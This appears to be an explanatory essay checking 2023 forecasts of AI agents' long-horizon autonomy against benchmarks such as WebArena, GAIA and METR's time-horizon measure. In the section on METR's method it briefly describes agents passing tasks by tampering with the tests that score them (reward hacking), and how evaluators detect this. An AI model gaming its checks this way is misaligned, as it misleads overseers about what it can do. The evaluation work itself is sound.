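# Testing 2023 projections of AI capability against the growth of long-horizon agentic ability

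## What long-horizon agentic ability is, and where it stood in 2023

Long-horizon agentic ability is an AI system's ability to carry out work that takes many dependent steps without a person's help. Unlike answering a question in a chat window, tracking down a software fault requires this ability, because the system has to read the code, try a repair, run the program, look at the new error and decide what to try next, perhaps for hours. In 2023 the best language models could hold a fluent conversation but seldom finished a job of more than a few minutes. Several forecasters guessed how far they would get. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, for example, guessed that a hypothetical model of 2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or steer it.

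### From chat model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can explain how to book a train ticket but cannot book one. An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again until it stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command on a computer or opening a web page. The model replies with an action, sometimes after writing out some reasoning. The scaffold carries out the action on a separate machine and adds the action and its outcome to the end of the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt back to the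 model for the next action. A run ends when the agent returns an answer or is clearly making no progress.

So the growing prompt is most of the agent's memory, and in 2023 it was short. Two of the four agents in that study ran on a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's March 2023 model, that had room for about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. When the prompt filled up, the simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions. More elaborate scaffolds let the agent delegate a subtask to a fresh copy of the model, but the copy started with only the message the first one sent, which often left out something essential, such as the login details.

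### How an early mistake spreads

A long-horizon task is a coherent piece of work with many dependent steps, so it can't be split into short independent tasks. A large amount of work is not enough to make a task long-horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley non-profit that published the Kinniment study, illustrates this on its public page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems. Solving them all is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is a long-horizon task because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

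Kinniment and colleagues describe a run that shows the effect of dependence between steps. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, had to ensure that a program on a server would always restart within five minutes of a reboot or crash. It began sensibly by installing a scheduler and setting it to run a restart script every five minutes. To write the script, the agent needed the program's location, but it guessed instead of checking and got the location wrong.

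The wrong address caused no error at that point, because saving a script does not check the addresses in it. The agent wrote the rest of the script around its guess, so the script would have tried to start a program that was not there. Then it decided to test its work by stopping the running program. The usual command for this was missing from the machine, so the agent improvised a replacement that targeted any process with the program's name in it. The program was a stand-in for the agent's own scaffold. If the real scaffold had been running on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down during the test.

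Most of those later steps were reasonable responses to a false belief, and this is the general difficulty with long tasks. If every step has to go right and the agent can't repair mistakes, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 95% per step, it finishes about one in 170. Real agents do better than this because they recover from some errors, as even the 2023 agents did, especially when the error message was informative. Progress on long tasks can therefore come from better recovery as well as fewer mistakes, and a small gain per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish.

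### Why a projection has to cover autonomy

How much work a system adds depends largely on how often it needs a person. If an agent works for R minutes and then waits while a person spends c minutes checking and redirecting it, one person doing this full-time can keep (R + c) / c such agents busy. With five-minute checks, that is three agents if each works for ten minutes at a time, and 193 if each works for two eight-hour days.

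The larger number is too optimistic, since hardly anyone can check two days of work in five minutes. If the check takes an hour, one person can keep 17 agents going; if it takes half a working day, five. These figures are invented, but they show that long runs are most useful when the work is quick to check, which a forecast of "several days" alone doesn't show.

There is also a threshold between a very low error rate and none. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) point out in *GAIA* that a system with a 1% error rate on a task and a system with no errors get nearly identical scores, but only the first still needs a person in the loop. A projection about test scores can therefore come true well before a projection about unattended work does.

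### Agents that looped and stalled

The best-known early agent was AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into subtasks and work through them with web browsing and file tools. According to Fast Company, Richards first wanted an agent to email him the day's AI news, and found that existing models struggled with long-term planning. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared around the same time. Fortune (2023) described it as software that turns GPT-4, which normally just outputs words, into an assistant that can act across the internet, and suggested that it could plan and run a marketing campaign.

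In practice, it mostly could not. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with both programs and found no practical use that either handled well. AutoGPT often repeated the same subtask, which developers attributed to its poor memory of what it had already done. Each pass through the loop also added to the GPT-4 bill.

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four easy tasks: the password search, a phone call through an online service, a list of the most-read BBC articles and a Wikipedia lookup. More than half of one agent's failures ended in a repetitive loop.

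The phishing run lasted more than a hundred actions with almost no human intervention, but here too an early mistake undermined the work. The agent delegated the background research without mentioning the target's university, the research turned up a different person with the same name, and the agent wrote its email for the wrong person. It ended by repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. The run was quite long for 2023, but it is hard to say that the agent completed a long task.

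These were simple scaffolds around models that nobody had trained for the purpose. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that their results set no upper limit on what the same models could do, and that caution applies to every score from this period.

### The first benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in July 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a shop-management system, plus a map and an encyclopedia. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums in the encyclopedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in the right project. A program then checks whether the file is correct, regardless of which links the agent clicked.

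The revised version of *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. The earlier result, 10.59%, appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. About half of their failures were slips such as misreading the request or leaving out part of the answer.

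GPT-4 scored poorly partly because the prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible and scored 11.70%. Deleting the instruction raised the same model's score to 14.41%, so it is safer to treat any agent score as a measure of the model together with its scaffold and prompt.

These tasks were also short. The students needed 110 seconds on average, although the tasks were long-horizon for an agent, as Zhou and colleagues call them.

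GAIA followed in November 2023, from a team at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT. It has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. For a typical easy one, the agent has to find how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. The person who wrote that question took eight steps and eight minutes to reach the answer, which is 90. Overall, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, reading files and calculating) answered 15%. The results by level of difficulty, from Mialon and colleagues, are more telling:

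| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average time people took | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |

People's scores barely fell as the questions got longer, while those of every version of GPT-4 fell to zero. The 15% score also overstates autonomy, because a person chose the plugins by hand for each question. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, scored just under 5% when the levels are weighted by their number of questions, compared with about 4% for GPT-4 with no tools, so the loop on its own had added almost nothing.

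Agents have since improved on GAIA. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) correctly answered 64.8% of its 165 public validation questions.

### The terms of the measurement

WebArena and GAIA give percentages, and a percentage on one set of tasks is little help in testing a forecast stated in days. The two can be connected by measuring a task's difficulty in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to finish it. An agent's time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%, according to a curve fitted to its results. Doubling time is the number of months the best models' time horizon takes to double.

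METR introduced this measure only in 2025, so the figure for GPT-4 is a later estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 4 minutes on METR's collection of 228 software tasks. This means GPT-4 had a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 minutes, such as looking up a fact online. The rest of the check starts from this estimate, but it is imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian also find that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so horizons of 4 and 15 minutes may reflect quite similar abilities. The estimate also covers only software work. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that took people less than two minutes on average, GPT-4 failed about six times in seven.

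Time horizon is different from run length, which is how long an agent works before it stops, gets stuck or needs a person. METR warns against confusing the two. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may run for much less than two hours. But AutoGPT spent an average of 11.7 minutes on GAIA's Level 2 questions, longer than people did, and got almost all of them wrong. Steinhardt's guess was about how long a system would run, so its score depends on whether it refers to time horizon or run length.

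Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task or a slightly altered one. A 50% horizon does not measure this. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could therefore rely on it for some two-hour jobs, but would have to check all its work without knowing which jobs those were.

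A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check, like the museum route or the trial enrolment. In a judgment task, only a knowledgeable person can assess the quality of the work, often after a delay. Such a person might assess whether a research plan is worth a year's funding, or whether new software will be easy to maintain. Most of the evidence on agents comes from verifiable tasks because they are easy to score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test, so results from verifiable tasks probably overstate what agents can do on other tasks.

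### The order of the check

Settling what the forecast means comes before measurement in the steps below, because a scorer who measures first can usually find some reading of the forecast that fits the results.

1. State the claim: which systems, what kind of work, how long, with how much help, and by what date.
2. Measure the length of task that agents complete at a stated success rate.
3. Fit the trend to measurements from several dates, to get a doubling time.
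4. Test reliability, by repeating tasks and varying them slightly.
5. Test other kinds of work, in particular work through a computer's screen and judgment tasks, because software tasks dominate the horizon measurements.
6. Compute the error, meaning how far the measurements run ahead of the projection or behind it.
7. Give the verdict, separately for each part of the claim if the parts came out differently.

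## Turning a 2023 projection into a claim that can be checked

Steinhardt's guess about several days is one sentence in a long essay, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, published on 7 June 2023. The sentence doesn't specify how long a day is, what the system has to get done in that time, or how much help it may have. A scorer's choices on these points can change the target by a factor of ten or more.

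### What Steinhardt projected

Steinhardt preferred to forecast AI by measuring how fast a quantity has been growing, extending that rate, and then considering what might slow it down or speed it up. He argued that the usual method, adding improvements that feel reasonable to the best current system, makes people guess too low in a fast-moving field. To forecast how many copies of a model its developer could run in 2030, for example, he started from projections of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). He estimated that the developer would have enough capacity for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 400,000 to 10 million years.

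Limited autonomy was one of three obstacles he saw to using all this capacity. The others were that the system's skills would differ from a person's, and that real-world experiments take time and money. Models in 2023 could write only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got "stuck", meaning that the quality of their output collapsed. He expected GPT2030, his name for the hypothetical system, to get further before this happened, and gave a "very rough" figure of several human-equivalent days of work. He also expected it to work at about five times human speed, so a person would have to step in every several hours.

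Steinhardt did not base that guess on a growth rate. METR's time-horizon measure was still two years away, so he had only a starting point and a hunch about the end point. One of the first readers to comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asked him where the number came from. Steinhardt also gave no range for it. For speed, which he could measure, his range ran from half to 20 times human speed, a factor of 40. It would be odd to hold a guess made without data to a tighter standard than that, so being off by a factor of two in either direction should hardly count as a miss.

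Steinhardt was more specific about where such a system would matter most. He named three conditions:

1. The task uses skills in which the system is strong compared with people.
2. Any data it needs from the outside world is quick and easy to collect.
3. The task splits in advance into pieces that the system can do reliably, or it has a clear, automatic measure of progress.

Mathematics research meets all three, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Machine-learning research partly meets them. He expected GPT2030 to run machine-learning experiments by itself and produce the plots and write-ups, while graduate students and research scientists chose the direction and judged the results.

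These conditions describe the work where a limit of several days would do the least harm, because an automatic check can replace a person's guidance. I think it would therefore be backwards to read them as the list of tasks that the several-days guess is about.

### How long "several human-equivalent days" is

A day might mean eight hours of work or 24 hours on the clock, and "several" might mean two to five. The table shows what each reading implies at Steinhardt's expected speed.

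| Reading | Hours of human time | Real time at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two working days | 16 | 3.2 hours |
| Three working days | 24 | 4.8 hours |
| Five working days | 40 | 8 hours |
| Two 24-hour days | 48 | 9.6 hours |
| Three 24-hour days | 72 | 14.4 hours |
| Five 24-hour days | 120 | 24 hours |

Steinhardt's remark about oversight every several hours fits working days better than 24-hour days. Three working days come to just under five hours of real time, while three 24-hour days come to more than fourteen, which few people would call several hours.

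Elsewhere in the essay, though, he counted all 24 hours of each day. He converted the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, into about 3,400 years of human work, a figure that is only correct if people think for all 525,600 minutes of the year. He used both conventions, probably without much thought. Working days are the better choice for a scorer because agent benchmarks measure human time as time spent working, so a task that takes someone three days counts as about 24 hours rather than 72.

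That gives a central value of 24 hours, and a range of 16 to 40.

The oversight interval is a poor test of the projection by itself because it depends on speed as much as on autonomy. The same 24 hours of work would last two days at half human speed and 72 minutes at 20 times human speed. Steinhardt also thought that a developer could push the system to 125 times human speed by accepting a fivefold loss in total output. At that speed, the system would meet the projection exactly even though a person would have to step in about every twelve minutes.

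### The same guess in tokens

Steinhardt used a conversion that turns human time into amounts of text. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, by the estimate he adopted, and a word is about 1.33 tokens, so a minute of human thought is worth about 500 tokens. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the models of 2023 got stuck after

3,000 / 500 = 6 minutes,

and even 4,500 tokens would be only nine. Three eight-hour days come to

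3 × 8 × 60 × 500 = 720,000 tokens.

The projection is therefore a 240-fold increase in run length over seven years. Its starting point is close to GPT-4's 4-minute time horizon, which is reassuring, although a time horizon measures difficulty rather than run length.

When Steinhardt tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it produced 493 tokens a minute, so human-equivalent time and clock time were practically the same. The two soon diverged. According to a later comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, one version of GPT-4 produced around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release but only around 1,200 some time later. The same 720,000 tokens would take that model four hours at the first speed and ten hours at the second, with no change in what it could do. A scorer should therefore never compare a run's clock time directly with "several days".

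The conversion from days to tokens is rough. The figure of 380 words a minute describes thought in abbreviated fragments. Writing those fragments out as full sentences would give about 4,200 words a minute, making three days equivalent to 8 million tokens. Steinhardt also suspected that 1.33 tokens a word was too low. At two tokens a word, and still 380 words a minute, three days would be equivalent to 1.1 million tokens. He noted that models are wordier than people, so each of their words conveys less.

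A more basic problem is that an agent can write 720,000 tokens without making progress, as the looping agents of 2023 showed on a smaller scale. Ten copies that each write 72,000 tokens also reach the total, but none of them has worked for more than 2.4 human-equivalent hours. The token version is a useful rough test of run length if the scorer counts only one continuous line of work and stops counting when progress stops.

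### What has to succeed, and with how much help

Time horizon is a fairer main test of Steinhardt's projection than run length, though run length is worth reporting next to it. Steinhardt wrote that the system would "run" for several days, which sounds like run length, but he was explaining when people could hand over complex tasks. A system that ran for three days and finished nothing would be no use for that. A strict run-length test would also wrongly fail an agent that finished a three-day task in an hour.

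The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Saying that a system can run for three days before it needs help most naturally describes a typical run, so about half of all runs would get that far. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk of getting stuck is the same in every hour. If half of runs last 24 working hours, the share that last *t* hours is 0.5^(t/24), so 80% last 7.7 hours and 90% last 3.6. For 80% to last the full 24 hours, half would have to last 75 hours, or more than nine working days. Requiring 80% instead of 50% thus triples the target. Real agents may not fail at a constant rate, but most of the claim remains undefined until the scorer sets a success rate.

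Steinhardt did not restrict his guess to any field, and his own example from machine learning includes results that people have to judge. An agent that could manage three-day programming jobs with automatic tests, but nothing else of that length, would satisfy only a narrower version of the claim than the one he wrote. It makes sense to test both automatically scored work and work that people must judge, and to report the results separately.

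The hardest choice concerns steering. Steinhardt's wording was "reset or steered by external feedback", and taken literally that would disqualify every agent, since even an error message is external feedback. In his next sentence he spoke of human oversight, so it is reasonable to count only steering by a person. Some cases remain:

- A scaffold may clear a full prompt and restart the model from its own notes. This is a reset in a sense, but nobody had to step in, so the run continues.
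- A person may approve a payment or grant access to a file. This tells the agent nothing about how to do the work, so it is not steering. "Try the other database" is.
- A ten-page brief may contain a lot of guidance that would otherwise have come on the second day. The scorer should keep the instructions and compare agents only on the same ones.
- The person may have changed their mind about what they want. One reader of the essay thought this would be the main reason to check on a system after three days, much as a capable employee still has to talk to a manager. Such a check says little about the agent, unless it had misread instructions that were clear from the start.

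With these choices, the projection is that by the end of 2030, the best AI agents will have at least an even chance of finishing tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours of work. The tasks are a mix of computer work, including some that requires judgment, and nobody corrects or redirects the agents. A measured task length between 16 and 40 hours counts as a hit, though others could reasonably choose a different range.

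### Other projections in human time

A month before Steinhardt's essay, Richard Ngo proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at looking up facts or blurring part of a photograph, and a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams and diagnosing patients. A 1-day AGI would have to beat them at developing new apps and reviewing scientific papers, and a 1-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system.

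Ngo judged the systems of early 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs. Time horizon is a much more lenient measure because it does not require a system to beat experts on most tasks. GPT-4's horizon, measured later, was 4 minutes, which is 240 times Ngo's one second. Putting software time horizons directly on Ngo's scale would make his forecast look too low on the day he published it, so the comparison has to be between rates of growth.

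He did give a rate, in reply to a question from Kokotajlo. He speculated that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, but called this a rough ballpark and said that somebody could probably persuade him to double or halve it. Counting a day as 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), he expected coherent work over multiple days in six to seven years, so in 2029 or 2030, which is about the same date as Steinhardt's. For three eight-hour days, the same rate gives 7.4 years, or late 2030.

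Ngo also made predictions for the end of 2025, each with more than 50% confidence. He predicted that AI systems would design, code and distribute whole apps on their own, though not the most complex ones. They would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. But the best humans would still be better, though much slower, at robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days. The prediction about ten-minute tasks is nearly impossible to score as written, because a single odd task on which a person still wins would refute it. The prediction about multi-day plans is the most useful here because it sets an upper limit on what he expected.

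Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected to the scale. He thought AI might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month, but that language models would never be able to do a month of original research into a new kind of lidar (a laser sensor). Ngo replied that he did not expect AI to become able to do all one-month tasks at once, only closer together than people would otherwise expect. If Byrnes is right, the average over a mixed set of tasks depends more on the mix than on the agent, which is another reason to report different kinds of work separately.

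Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, disagreed with both Ngo and Steinhardt about how quickly AI systems would progress beyond day-long tasks. In his reply to Steinhardt, he predicted that once a system could reliably run for a subjective day across many diverse tasks, it would very rapidly learn to run for weeks, months, years and then indefinitely, because he expected the skills to carry over from one length to the next. In his exchange with Ngo, he added a second reason, that AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. He put Ngo's view at 25 seconds in 2025, 100 in 2026 and 500 in 2027, and his own at 100 seconds, 2,000 seconds and infinity for the same years.

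The prediction about weeks and months has no date. It applies only once an agent can reliably do a day's work on many kinds of task, so a 50% horizon of one day on software would not be enough. Kokotajlo admitted that his view and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". However, he also made a dated claim that is easier to check. He said that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do everything Ngo thought it would still be worse at when 2025 ended, including plans over multiple days, except perhaps manual labor. That puts multi-day work about three years earlier than Steinhardt did.

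### Projections of jobs and milestones

*AI Timelines* is a written debate on these questions from November 2023 between Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Doing those jobs is much harder than working autonomously for several days. An agent could finish most three-day tasks and still be unable to hold a job that requires remembering last month's decisions, so these estimates can't be converted into a task length in hours.

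Erdil's description of his median world is closer to Steinhardt's subject and also concerns 2030. He thought AI would help AI researchers that year but would not automate everything an engineer does. Systems might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code, or judge poorly which research directions were promising. Like Steinhardt, he expected people to keep choosing the research direction, but he doubted that agents would do the engineering reliably.

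The dialogue also contains a scenario from Kokotajlo in which people leave a general-purpose assistant agent running in the background from the third quarter of 2024, millions treat its successor almost as a coworker by late 2025, and superintelligence arrives in the third quarter of 2026. He explained in a later comment that this was a thought experiment to find out how the others would react to each step, and that his median for AGI was 2027, so it would be wrong to score the scenario as his forecast. One participant had already warned that the steps were too vague to tell whether they had happened.

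Cotra had a more measurable expectation, but she wrote it down only in a later review of the dialogue. She recalled expecting that by the end of 2024, agents would reliably do moderately difficult 30-minute tasks as well as experts in a variety of fields, but would struggle with tasks of more than an hour. This is nearly a time horizon, but it deserves less weight than a forecast from 2023 because she recorded it after seeing the results, even though they did not make it look accurate.

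On 14 July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). An AI would have to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which means July 2025 at the earliest.

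"As little as" makes the claim hard to refute, since an agent that first passes in 2029 would not contradict it. The amount is also ambiguous. Fortune, reporting on his forthcoming book a few weeks earlier, described the task as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which suggests that the agent must end up with $1 million. If the million is revenue instead, a shop with a 10% margin would pass with only $100,000 in profit. Luck also matters a great deal in retail. If someone starts a thousand such agents and one reaches the target, the test as written is passed, so a scorer would need to know how many attempts there were and how often capable people succeed with the same money.

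The largest set of projections comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 when each of 39 tasks would be feasible. Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and also at least a 50% chance that it could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without help. Their combined estimate for when AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper was 12 years, or about 2035, and for researching and writing one it was 19 years, or about 2042.

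"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to, so the lack of a product that does the task in 2028 isn't enough to show that a forecast for that year was too high. The dates also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that outdo people at every task, the median was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. The published dates combine the two, so a milestone that arrives a few years early or late is weak evidence that the respondents were wrong.

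### What would count as a miss

In the table, "too high" means that AI systems turned out less capable than projected. An early success can show, years before the deadline, that a projection was too low, but we can't tell that one was too high until its deadline has passed. When projections are medians or 50% chances, a single miss is unremarkable, and only a run of misses in the same direction is good evidence about the forecaster.

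| Claim | Date made | Quantity | Too high if | Too low if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: several human-equivalent days without steering | June 2023 | 24 hours of human time (16 to 40) at 50% success, by the end of 2030 | Under 16 hours at the end of 2030 | Over 40 hours at any point before then |
| Steinhardt: agents run and write up machine-learning experiments under human direction | June 2023 | Share of the work that people still do in 2030 | People still have to run the experiments | Agents also choose the direction and judge the results |
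| Ngo: agents build whole apps, but people stay ahead on multi-day plans | May 2023 | Performance against the best people at the end of 2025 | Agents cannot build and distribute an app alone | Agents already beat the best people on multi-day plans |
| Ngo: multi-day coherence in six to seven years | May 2023 | Tenfold growth in *t* every 18 months | Tenfold growth takes over three years | Tenfold growth takes under nine months |
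| Kokotajlo: after a reliable day, weeks and months follow very rapidly | 2023 | Growth in task length after reliable one-day work on diverse tasks | Growth continues at its earlier pace | Not possible, as the claim has no upper limit |
| Kokotajlo: AI can pursue plans over multiple days | 2023 | Success on multi-day plans by the end of 2027 | Agents still cannot do this reliably at the end of 2027 | Agents could already do it by the end of 2025 |
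| Cotra: reliable on 30-minute tasks, weak above an hour | Late 2023, recalled later | Reliability by task length at the end of 2024 | Agents are unreliable at 30 minutes | Agents are reliable above an hour |
| Erdil: AI helps engineers but cannot do everything they do | November 2023 | Range of an AI engineer's work that agents can do in 2030 | Agents are little help to engineers | Agents can do all of it |
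| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil: AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | November 2023 | Medians of about 2027, 2036 and 2063 | The year passes without it | It happens many years earlier |
| Suleyman: an agent makes $1 million from $100,000 | July 2023 | Profit within a few months, and share of attempts that succeed, from July 2025 | Agents are still nowhere near it many years later | Agents did it before July 2025 |
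| Grace and colleagues: AI builds a payment site and fine-tunes a model alone | Fall 2023 | At least a 50% chance of feasibility by 2028 | No lab could build such a system within a year at the end of 2028 | Agents do both several years earlier |
| Grace and colleagues: AI replicates, and later writes, a high-quality machine-learning paper | Fall 2023 | 50% chance of feasibility by about 2035 and 2042 | No lab could build such a system within a year at those dates | Agents do it many years earlier |

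## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

Steinhardt's guess, as read above, is 24 hours of human time at a 50% success rate, so scoring it requires a measurement of agents in the same units. The main one is the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced in March 2025. They gave the same tasks to people and to AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time human experts took strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed, which makes it possible to express an agent's ability as a length of time.

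### Timing people and running agents

METR starts with tasks that a person can do without knowing anything about the project beyond the instructions and files supplied. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with a program that scores the result. These requirements rule out a good deal of ordinary work, but they let METR score a thousand runs in the same way.

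Next, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of the original paper, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached an eight-hour limit. METR typically collects about four attempts per task.

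A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 135 minutes, the human time is (60 × 90 × 135)^(1/3) = 90 minutes, while the ordinary average is 95. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four. When too few people have succeeded, or nobody has tried, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-control test. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks lack a valid set of measured times.

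METR then sets up the agent. It tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The scaffold may be simple or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The development tasks are separate from the test tasks because tuning a scaffold on the test would inflate the score. The agent then makes six independent runs at each test task, up to a limit on time and tokens. In theory, this process takes about a day, but METR says it usually takes one to two weeks because equipment breaks down or tasks need repair.

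The raw scores can be wrong in both directions. An agent may pass by cheating, for example by tampering with the test that scores it, which researchers call reward hacking. Undetected cheating makes the measured horizon too long, so METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before anyone changes a score. An agent may also fail only because it ran out of tokens, which makes the horizon too short, so METR checks that the token budget was large enough.

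### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the number of minutes the task takes a human. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a larger *a*, other things being equal, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

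Suppose an agent makes six runs at each of six tasks. These data are invented.

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 100% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 83% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 67% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 33% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 17% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 0% | 3% |

These results are most probable when a = 8.78 and b = 1.37. At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = a / b = 6.41 and the 50% horizon is 2^6.41, or 85 minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is 1.39, so log₂(t) = (8.78 − 1.39) / 1.37 = 5.39 and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes.

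The 85-minute horizon comes from a curve fitted to all six tasks, none of which takes 85 minutes, so results on much shorter or longer tasks can move it. If the agent had succeeded in three of its six runs at the eight-hour task, with everything else the same, the 50% horizon would rise to about 134 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to 32 minutes, even though the agent had done better. The unexpected successes would flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length. METR uses far more tasks, so each one matters less, but a handful of long tasks can still shift an estimate.

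Real curves are flatter than the invented one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's estimates of GPT-5's horizons, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.57. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 should succeed 36% of the time. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of around 30 seconds, though I would not rely on that figure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

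Many tasks belong to families of close variants, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so that a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. To get an interval around the estimate, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It draws families at random from the data, then tasks within them, then runs, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but it does not account for error in the human times.

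### What a horizon means

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa, who was lead author on the original paper, describes a time horizon as an amount of serial human labor, in which one step follows another, rather than an agent's running time.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks mostly because it consistently finishes some and consistently fails others, rather than having an even chance at each. In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, all six runs ended the same way on about two thirds of the tasks. If every task had been a coin flip, that would have happened on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶). Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at a single task all ended the same way 83% of the time, while a statistical model that treats runs as independent would predict about 60%.

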